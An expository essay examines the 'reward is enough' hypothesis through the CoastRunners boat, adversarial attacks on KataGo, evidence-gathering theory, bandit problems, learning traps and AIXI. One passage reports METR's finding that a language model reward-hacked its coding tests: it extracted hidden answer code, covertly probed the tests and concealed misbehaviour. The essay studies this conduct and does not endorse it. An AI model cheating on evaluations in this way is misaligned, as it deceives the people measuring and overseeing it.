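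ARC-AGI-3 favours systems that keep notes. Its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, as ARC Prize says, so a page of shorthand can hold nearly everything a player needs to know. The games are also short; in the foundation's tests, people attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. Testing Sutton and Silver's argument would require following systems through months of varied work and comparing those that keep notes with those whose weights keep changing.

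## A racing boat and a Go program: high reward, foolish play

Four years before Silver and Sutton called for systems that learn from their own experience, they and their colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence. In their view, perception, memory, planning, language and the other abilities people associate with intelligence exist because they help an agent get more reward. If they are right, a system that gets as much reward as possible in a world like ours could hardly be stupid.

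The first example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The second is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. The robot would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones. It might also predict messes by listening to conversations, and encourage young children to make less mess.

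A designer could produce any one of these abilities by rewarding it directly, but that would prove little. Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities would develop even if the reward had nothing obvious to do with them. An agent that received one point for each round pebble it collected might study the tides, persuade people to help and found a company to collect pebbles.

This depends on a rich environment. A player can maximise reward in the coin game without language or memory, by guessing "one head" every time. The program AlphaZero received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and when to play safe, but nothing about the world outside the board.

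The agent must also have limited memory and limited time to think. For example, a lion keeps approaching while the agent decides whether to run. Without these limits, the agent could be an enormous lookup table and still get the reward.

Even a limited agent needs to learn only where the future is uncertain. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so it needs some inborn knowledge. But a human child might grow up in the Arctic or in Africa, become a hunter or a farmer, and live through locusts or war. If twenty such things could each go one of two ways, about a million (2²⁰) different lives would be possible. A brain that can hold the knowledge needed for only a few hundred of those lives can't be ready for all of them at birth, so it has to learn what its own life requires. On this view, a limited agent in a varied world can't get much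 reward without updating its beliefs, even though updating isn't part of what intelligence means.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents learning by trial and error could reach general intelligence in practice. They don't guarantee how quickly this would happen, and they accept that someone could construct environments where learning fails. Sutton told AIhub that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it.

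### Objections to the hypothesis

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward. Saying that maximising reward produces intelligence is then like a Molière character's claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton gave this objection some support when he told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

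The claim about particular abilities is not circular, though. An agent might find a simple trick that brings in a lot of reward without any planning or social skill. Whether many such tricks exist is a factual question, and the hypothesis would be wrong if they did.

Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among actions already available. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat, however useful that would be. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of Go, a method of searching through future moves, and a network that assigned a probability to each move from a given board position. It had no way to try stacking the stones or throwing the board on the floor.

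This is true, but combining the available moves can still produce something new. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences even though it could only place one stone at a time. The objection is a better argument for giving some of the credit for AlphaZero's success to the people who reduced Go to a form it could learn.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Its designer would have to rule this out beforehand, because nobody can let a robot learn by trial and error that it must not kill. A more capable robot needs more of these rules.

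That is a good reason not to build such a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot would be unintelligent. Getting rid of a family that fights back would take a lot of perception and planning. Silver and colleagues claim only that reward produces these abilities, not that the agent will use them as its owner would like.

Glukhov also doubts that people maximise reward. A typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by doing something else, and a typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing. One could reply that people also get reward from things other than money, such as excitement or a sense of calling. But if any motive counts as reward once someone has acted on it, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis, which is then open again to Roitblat's charge of circularity.

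Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward could produce learning and imitation. Their doubt is whether one number can represent goals that conflict. Suppose the kitchen robot has three options, each with a score for cleanliness and for safety:

| Option | Cleanliness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub with harsh chemicals | 10 | 0 |
| Leave the kitchen alone | 0 | 10 |
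| Use a milder cleaner | 4 | 4 |

The obvious way to combine the two scores is a weighted sum, with weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on safety. The three options then score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot use the milder cleaner, although many owners would prefer it.

The designer could instead set the robot's reward to the lower of the two scores. The options would then get 0, 0 and 4, and the robot would choose the milder cleaner. This reward is still a single number, so the example shows only that a weighted sum can be too crude.

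A harder case is an owner who would give up any amount of cleanliness for the slightest gain in safety. No single number can represent that preference if safety can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. But if safety comes in whole steps and cleanliness runs from 0 to 10, a reward of 11 points per step of safety is enough. The problem is therefore probably small in practice.

Vamplew and colleagues make the more practical argument that a robot tracking cleanliness and safety separately can adjust almost at once if a baby arrives and safety suddenly matters more. A robot given only the combined score has to relearn which actions are safe. Slow relearning counts against a system's intelligence in the learning sense, though it doesn't show that a single reward can't produce intelligence.

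### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners, and the agent found the kind of shortcut that could count against the hypothesis. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they used the points as the reward because they assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) describes the points as a proxy for winning.

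The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it didn't finish the race. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the course has 20 targets, each worth one point, and takes a minute to complete. A boat that races properly earns 20 points a minute. If a lap of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits three targets, a boat that circles earns 24 points a minute, so an agent rewarded only with points should circle.

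The agent therefore chose its means well. Racing earned fewer points than circling, so circling was not a dominated choice in Dominitz and Manski's sense, though it was close to the worst thing the boat could do given what the designers wanted. This is reward hacking, which means collecting the specified reward in a way that defeats the purpose of specifying it.

The designers made an understandable mistake. DeepMind (2020), the Google laboratory where Silver worked, also treats the boat as a case of badly specified reward. People who are trying to finish the race hit targets on the way, so among human players a high score may well go with good racing. That stopped being true when an agent looked for the most points by any route.

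DeepMind notes that extra rewards along the way can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer measures how far round the course the boat is, and after each step pays

bonus = progress now − progress before

A boat that goes from 30% of the course to 50% earns 20 points. If it then circles back to 30%, it loses those 20 points, so a complete lap of the lagoon earns nothing. The boat's total bonus depends only on where it starts and ends. The designer can add a large reward for finishing, and the bonuses will guide the boat towards it without offering a better alternative.

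Updating more on the points would not have helped the agent realise it was in a race. Suppose it had considered two possibilities, either that its designers wanted it to hit targets or that they wanted it to finish and the targets only marked the route. Circling earns the same points in both cases, so by Bayes' rule the points would not have changed its confidence in either.

A person who plays CoastRunners favours the second possibility because she has seen races before. OpenAI suggested giving agents similar experience by training them on many games, so that they could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. It also suggested letting the agent imitate human players, or having people occasionally judge how it was doing. These methods all supply information about the designers' purpose that the score leaves out, but they can also go wrong. In OpenAI's example, an agent learns from racing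 games that driving off the road loses only a few points, and wrongly concludes that it doesn't matter much elsewhere.

The boat is only weak evidence against the reward hypothesis, because a video game in which three targets keep reappearing is not the rich environment Silver and his colleagues had in mind. But a richer environment may also offer more tricks for gaining reward, and a more capable agent would be better at finding them.

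### A champion with a blind spot

The boat got a high score, but KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, was trained to win and still lost games to a simple strategy.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

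In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a copy of KataGo whose weights did not change. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

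The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

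The adversary beats KataGo only because it exploits a particular weakness, not because it is a better Go player. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, and KataGo beats professionals who would beat those amateurs.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the adversary's strategy from records of its games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during the games. According to Wang and colleagues, he also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server. He could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would normally beat anyone.

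The failure looks worse because KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a losing game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. It chose the moves it expected to bring the most reward, as a reward maximiser does, but its expectations were badly wrong.

KataGo could have detected the danger, unlike the player in Legg and Hutter's example who gets shot for saying yes to the thirteenth $10 note. KataGo had access to the whole board, and a human amateur could see the threat. It played stupidly when judged by its own goal of winning.

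A player who updated between games would soon have noticed that something was wrong. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her opponent has found a trick that wins 97% of games. Otherwise, she trusts her estimates, so she expects to lose only 1% of the games in which she is 99% sure of winning. After one such loss, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a trick to

(0.97 × 0.0001) / (0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01

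After a second loss it is about 48%, and after a third about 99%. She might not yet know what the trick is, but she would have an excellent reason to study the games and play differently. KataGo's weights were fixed, so it learned nothing from one game to the next and could lose the thousandth in the same way as the first. Search let it look further ahead during a game, but relied on the same faulty judgement of ring-shaped groups.

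Nobody can avoid the problem by building a complete table of Go, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers had it practise against the ring attack, as a sensible player would between games. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo had won all 50 of its games against the original adversary at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

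Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network, which recognises mainly local patterns, with a vision transformer. This tested whether KataGo misjudges large rings because it looks at the board in small pieces. They trained new attackers for each defence.

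| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
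| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But every defence failed against some new attacker, often one trained with a small fraction of the computing used to train the defender. These tests date from 2024, and KataGo's developers have since released new versions that may resist attacks better.

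The transformer result suggests that the type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak, because its opponent hasn't learned to reach them either. Self-play also produced AlphaZero, the main success that Silver and colleagues cite. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker, trained by another team, that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero at 800 visits.

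Silver and colleagues expect an agent to become robust if its environment contains opponents with many different strategies. Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore reply that KataGo's training environment lacked this variety, because it contained mostly KataGo. This reply is reasonable, but the condition is hard to check in advance. KataGo had beaten every kind of opponent people could think of, and its environment seemed varied enough until someone trained a program to attack it.

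Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. The difficulty is that the attacker can keep learning after the defender has stopped. They therefore suggest, among other things, letting the defending program update while an opponent is still looking for its weaknesses. A fixed rule can fail against an opponent that adapts, even if it was nearly unbeatable when its training ended.

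### Trained by reward or pursuing it

Training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, so the boat may not have wanted points and KataGo may not have wanted to win, although it is natural to say they did. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to change the agent's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Whether the trained agent is aiming at anything, and at what, is a separate question.

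Suppose someone froze the boat's weights and switched off the points. If its policy depended only on where the boat and the targets were, it would keep circling forever. Past reward would explain how it learned to circle, but it would no longer be getting any. An agent that pursued points would try something else once it noticed that they had stopped, and it might even look for a way to change the score directly.

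The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) separates two roles of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about what reward corresponds to in people and animals. Reward can be the signal that corrects an agent's expectations, or what the agent is trying to get. Standard theory uses one number for both.

The first role is easiest to see in a simple learning rule:

error = (reward + value of what comes next) − value expected

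new value = old value + error

A mouse hears a sound that means nothing to it, so it expects a value of 0. It then gets some cheese, a reward of 1. If nothing of value follows the cheese, the error is 1, and the sound now has a value of 1. The next time the mouse hears the sound and gets cheese, the error is 0, so the value doesn't change. The mouse has learned to value the sound, but we can't tell from the rule whether it is after the cheese or the signal in its brain.

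De Font-Reaulx argues that a good life for people can't be a matter of maximising the reward signal. If it were, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered the signal directly, which researchers call wireheading. People see similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it.

Another view is that people's reward is achieving goals they have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well. This view makes it hard to explain where those goals came from, because if people learned them, that learning must already have had some objective.

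He proposes that reward signals are evidence the mind uses to estimate how good things are. A pleasant taste is a reason to raise the estimate, much as an image on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. Other evidence can lower it, as when a person who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. On this account, someone who understood that a button was producing the signal would discount it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

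This seems a good description of the doughnut, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open what would make the estimate of goodness correct. He also accepts that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if what matters is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. The boat's points were misleading in this way. An agent that treated them as evidence could have discounted them only if it had other information about the race.

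Today's language models have far more information about what people want than the boat did, and they still hack rewards. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

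METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The model's time horizon depends enormously on how one counts these attempts:

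| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

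The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although Sol's behaviour is the same in both. Finding a hidden answer can take skill, so the cheating is evidence of some ability, but it doesn't show that Sol could have done the task, much as the boat's score didn't measure how well it could race.

Sol's cheating is harder to excuse than the boat's, because Sol used some methods that the task had ruled out. METR reports that the model reasoned about the test environment and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. This suggests that a lack of information about what people wanted was not the whole problem.

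But it doesn't show that Sol was pursuing reward. Developers train such models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and if cheating sometimes went unnoticed during training, it may have become a habit. One test would be to give Sol tasks it can solve honestly and make it clear that cheating will be detected and counted as failure. A model pursuing a high score should then stop cheating, while a model acting from habit might carry on. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, which would fit either explanation.

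## Learners who stop looking: the cost of gathering evidence

KataGo could lose to the same trick a thousand times because its weights were fixed. But a learner that can update may also stay wrong permanently if it stops gathering evidence. Whether stopping is stupid depends largely on what the learner would have to give up to gather more.

### Why a free look shouldn't hurt

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less.

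Suppose the heating engineer is 50% confident that a valve is faulty, and a customer offers her a fixed price to replace it. If the valve is the problem, she makes $100. If it isn't, she has to put things right at her own expense and loses $120. Accepting now is worth, on average,

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10

so she should decline. But suppose she can first run her usual test, which is right 75% of the time, for free. Half the time it will point to a fault. She will then be 75% confident, and accepting will be worth

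0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 120 = 45

If the test points to a sound valve, she declines. Looking first is therefore worth $22.50 on average, while deciding now is worth nothing.

The general proof works the same way. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, she can still do what she would have done without it, so choosing the best action for each result can't be worse on average:

average value of the best action for each result ≥ value of the best action without looking

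The two sides are equal if no result would change her choice. A test that was right only 52% of the time could never make her confident enough to accept, so it would neither help nor hurt her.

This is only true on average. There is a one in eight chance that the valve is sound but the 75% test indicates a fault, and she then loses $120 that she would have kept by not running the test.

### What the proof assumes

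The proof assumes that the agent can get the evidence without giving up anything, including time, and will update on it by Bayes' rule. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a gauge in poor light.

An agent that would overreact to evidence may do better not to gather it. If the engineer trusted the 52% test as much as the 75% one, she would accept whenever it indicated a fault, and lose $2.80 on average. A language model like Gemma 3 12B, which often followed advisers who were no better than a coin toss, could have the same problem.

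The proof also assumes that beliefs have no value of their own, which is not true of people who would rather not hear bad news. Finally, it assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Suppose two neighbours have identical old boilers and know that one will fail this winter, but not which. They are about to agree to split the repair bill. If they found out which boiler it was, the owner of the good one would back out, so both might reasonably prefer to make the agreement without finding out.

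The philosopher Lara Buchak challenges the assumption that a rational person has to maximise expected utility. She argues that expected utility theory can't capture some preferences that many people have about risk. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she describes situations in which the possible gains from evidence that isn't misleading don't offset the risk of misleading evidence.

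The engineer's test can be such a case. In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probability. If the test has pointed to a fault, accepting the job is then worth

−120 + 0.75² × 220 = 3.75

so the cautious engineer will accept. Before the test, however, she has an 87.5% chance of avoiding the loss and a 37.5% chance of making $100. Looking first is worth

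−120 + 0.875² × 120 + 0.375² × 100 ≈ −14

Declining without looking is worth 0, so she should turn down the free test. She would have to be quite cautious, but not absurdly so, to reason this way. By the same rule, she would refuse a coin toss in which she could win $100 or lose $34.

She could avoid the problem by running the test and sticking to a decision to ignore the result, so the evidence harms her only because she would act on it. Her preferences also violate the Sure Thing Principle, which Pettigrew (2024) discusses alongside Good's theorem in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Roughly, the principle is that if one plan is at least as good as another whatever you learn, you shouldn't prefer the other plan beforehand. Someone who finds this principle obvious will take the example as a reason to reject Buchak's theory rather than to avoid evidence.

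Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even by the standards of epistemic rationality. They also note that gathering evidence almost always takes time, effort or money.

### Giving up on the better slot machine

Suppose a player can choose between two slot machines. One always pays 50 cents. The other pays either $1 or nothing. It is equally likely to be a good machine, which pays 80% of the time, or a bad one, which pays 20% of the time. She can pull only one machine at a time, so she gives up a certain 50 cents whenever she tries the unfamiliar one. She also values a payout 10% less than the same payout one pull earlier.

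If her first pull of the unfamiliar machine wins nothing, her confidence that it is good should fall from 50% to 20%. A second loss should lower it to about 6%.

If the machine is good after all, it pays 30 cents a pull more than the familiar one, which adds up to $3 after discounting. If it is bad, every pull loses 30 cents. Suppose one more pull would tell her for certain which it is, which is more than a pull can really do. Trying it would still be worth only

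(1/17) × 3 − (16/17) × 0.30 ≈ −$0.11

compared with switching now. So she should switch to the familiar machine. Its payouts teach her nothing about the other one, so her belief stays at 6% and she never has a reason to go back.

The best plan is to keep pulling the unfamiliar machine until it has lost two more times than it has won. If the machine is good, 1 player in 16 will still reach that point and use the worse machine from then on, even though she updated her beliefs correctly and followed the best plan.

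In 1979 John Gittins found a convenient way to work out such plans. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) explains that a machine's Gittins index is a critical value at which the best plan is to stop playing the machine immediately. Here, the unfamiliar machine's index is the amount the familiar one would have to pay to make the player indifferent between the two. According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), a policy for such problems is optimal if and only if it always picks the option with the highest index.

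| Results so far | Chance that the machine is good | Expected payout of the next pull | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 cents | 70 cents |
| One loss | 20% | 32 cents | 54 cents |
| Two losses | 6% | 24 cents | 35 cents |

The index is higher than the expected payout because a pull also gives her information she can use later. After one loss, this information still makes another pull worthwhile. After two losses, the index is below the 50 cents she can get elsewhere.

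The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that an optimal player can settle on the worse option. He was studying shops that have to try different prices to learn which earns more. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) covers a much more general version of the problem. It shows that the agent's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, and that learning the whole truth is optimal only in some cases. In a related model with one safe and one risky option, *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows that the agent learns the truth in the long run only if it never stops trying the risky option.

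If the player were more patient, and valued each pull only 1% less than the one before, she would wait until the losses were three ahead of the wins, and would give up on a good machine only one time in 64. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that Gittins's rule leaves learning incomplete only if later rewards count for less. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the rule leads to complete learning when there is no discounting.

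### The hot stove effect

The slot player's lasting mistakes are all underestimates. If she overrates a bad machine, she keeps playing it and losing money until she gives up on it, but if she underrates a good one, she leaves and never sees the payouts that would correct her.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. It affects much simpler learners than the slot player. Suppose 100 people try a café where half the cups of coffee deserve 10 points and the other half deserve 0. Fifty of them get a bad cup, rate the café at 0 and never return. The other 50 go back once. Half of these get another good cup and rate the café at 10, while the rest get a bad one and rate it at 5. The average rating is

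(50 × 0 + 25 × 10 + 25 × 5) / 100 = 3.75

although the coffee deserves 5 on average. Nobody misjudged a cup, but the people with the lowest opinions were the ones who stopped collecting evidence.

A café whose coffee always deserved 5 would get an accurate rating from everyone. Learners will therefore tend to underrate variable options and drift towards predictable ones, even if they don't mind risk. Denrell and March propose this as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations avoid risk and resist change because of their character. Denrell later showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect occurs even if people don't avoid an option entirely, but only try it less often when they think it is worse.

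The effect doesn't always last in experiments. In *The road not taken*, about 300 participants first formed a false impression that the option they had seen most often was linked to the most common outcome. When they could then choose freely, their choices were uneven at first but became more even over time. By the end, the estimated link did not differ reliably from zero in either of the two groups. The researchers concluded that the experiment only weakly supported the idea that such biases sustain themselves. People who still try both options occasionally will probably correct many of their errors.

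### Learning traps in adults and children

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied a more persistent version. They call it a learning trap, meaning a false belief that survives extensive experience. Participants repeatedly chose whether to approach or avoid items that varied in two features. Only one combination of the features was harmful, so participants had to pay attention to both. Most paid attention to only one feature and avoided every item that shared it with the harmful combination, including items that would have been rewarding.

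Participants who saw the result only when they approached something tended to rely on one feature, while those who also saw what they would have got from the things they avoided tended to use both. This suggests that the trap comes largely from missing evidence rather than from failing to understand the rule. Rich and Gureckis trace it to selective attention, which normally helps people learn by letting them ignore irrelevant details. They had already found signs of the same bias in an earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015).

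In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) turned the task into a game with wooden blocks. Each block had spots or stripes, in black or white. Three of the four types, called "zaffs", made a machine show a happy face and earned the player a star or sticker. The fourth type made it show a sad face, and the player lost two. Players started with four stars or stickers and saw 16 blocks one at a time. If they put a block away without trying it, they learned nothing about it.

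In the first study, only 10% of 42 adults learned the correct rule, while 69% settled on a rule about colour or pattern alone. For example, an adult who saw that a white striped block was bad might avoid all white blocks and never discover that the white spotted ones were good. Someone who followed a one-feature rule perfectly would finish with 12 stars, while a perfect player could finish with 16.

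The third study compared 45 adults with 64 children. In the first four turns, after deciding whether to try a block, players also guessed whether it was a zaff. The column for blocks they expected to be bad comes from a statistical model fitted to those turns.

| Age | Zaffs tried | Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 89% | 76% | 8.8 |
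| 6 to 7 | 77% | 29% | 10.5 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.2 |

The children were more willing than the adults to lose stickers in order to find out more, but they didn't seem more optimistic, since their guesses were much like the adults'. They were also more likely to learn the correct rule, but age made no detectable difference once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for how many blocks each person had tried.

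In the fourth study, Liquin and Gopnik chose which blocks people saw tested. When people saw all four types, as a typical young child would have, 59% of children aged four and five and 43% of adults gave the correct rule. When they saw only three, as a typical adult would have, this fell to 16% of children and 6% of adults. So the adults' mistakes came mostly from the evidence they had gathered, not from how they reasoned about it.

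But the younger children knew more and still earned less than the adults. Part of the reason is that they went on trying blocks they had good reason to think were bad. The adults' caution might even have been sensible in such a short game. Each type of block appeared only four times. Suppose an adult sees a white spotted block for the first time and thinks there is a probability p that it is good. Trying it, and then using what she learns, is worth

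4p − 2(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is more than one third. If she is more than two thirds confident that the block is bad, she should leave it alone. If there were 100 white spotted blocks to come, she should try one even if she thought there was only a 2% chance that it was good.

More recent work suggests that the trap depends on the environment. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) found the same pattern when people got feedback only on what they approached, but the trap was weaker where losses were frequent. This was true even for participants who knew how common gains and losses were.

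### When giving up is a mistake

The slot player who gives up on a good machine has a false impression of it, but her 6% is the right degree of belief for her evidence, because one in 17 of the players who leave with the same record is leaving a good machine. She couldn't have known that she was the unlucky one, and any plan that made her less likely to leave a good machine would have cost her more on average with bad ones. She is like Legg and Hutter's player who says yes to the thirteenth banknote, except that the slot player loses much less and never finds out that she was wrong.

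A short-sighted player, who considers only the next pull, is much easier to criticise. Suppose the familiar machine paid 51 cents instead of 50. The unfamiliar one pays 50 cents a pull on average, so the short-sighted player would never try it. A player who planned ahead would try it and stop once losses outnumbered wins by two, a plan worth about 95 cents more. The short-sighted player has the same evidence and prior, but does worse because she ignores the value of what she might learn. If she also cares about later rewards, she acts unintelligently by her own standard, even though she maximises her immediate reward.

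Designers can make an agent less short-sighted by having it value information as well as reward. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* simulates a rat choosing between a small certain reward and a larger uncertain one. The rat prefers the uncertain option at first because it knows so little about it. If that option gives its reward half the time, the rat learns this within about ten trials and switches to the certain one. If it gives its reward three quarters of the time, the rat stays with it. But too much curiosity can reduce an agent's reward, as it did for the youngest children in Liquin and Gopnik's game.

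Even when a player plans ahead, whether she explores depends on her prior. If the slot player had started out believing that the unfamiliar machine had only a 1% chance of being good, her best plan would have been never to try it. A more extreme prior can stop even an ideal agent like AIXI from exploring. The player's plan also assumes that the machines stay the same. If someone repaired a bad machine after she stopped playing it, she wouldn't notice, so if machines can change, she should retry the ones she gave up on from time to time.

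Which age group played the block game most intelligently depends on the sense of intelligence used. The four- and five-year-olds did best in the learning sense, because they were the most likely to discover the rule, but the adults did better than them in the achievement sense, at least over 16 turns. The six- and seven-year-olds came close to succeeding in both senses, since they were more likely than the adults to learn the rule and their scores were not reliably lower.

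Good's theorem suggests a way to tell whether someone stopped looking because of the cost. Suppose a friend recorded the next twenty results from the machine the slot player abandoned, and offers to show them to her for free. Enough wins would change her mind, so if cost was her only reason for stopping, she should want to see them. If she refuses, she must have another reason, such as not wanting to find out that she was wrong.

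## AIXI: an ideal reward maximiser that can be made to act stupidly

The slot player had to consider only two kinds of machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives each one some weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for what it would learn and do afterwards.

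No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it as an ideal to compare real agents with. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it solves the problem of when to explore "automatically, or rather, implicitly". It begins very uncertain about its environment and explores when the reward it might discover outweighs the reward it would give up by exploring.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, though its actions depend on what it has seen. Like the coin player who counts heads, AIXI follows a fixed rule while its beliefs keep changing.

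Perfect updating and reward maximisation are not enough for intelligent behaviour. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI, which does both, can behave stupidly if it starts with the wrong prior.

### The score that AIXI maximises

The formula that Legg and Hutter proposed for intelligence adds up how well a policy does in every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

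Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the policy π. E is the set of all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count much more than complex ones.

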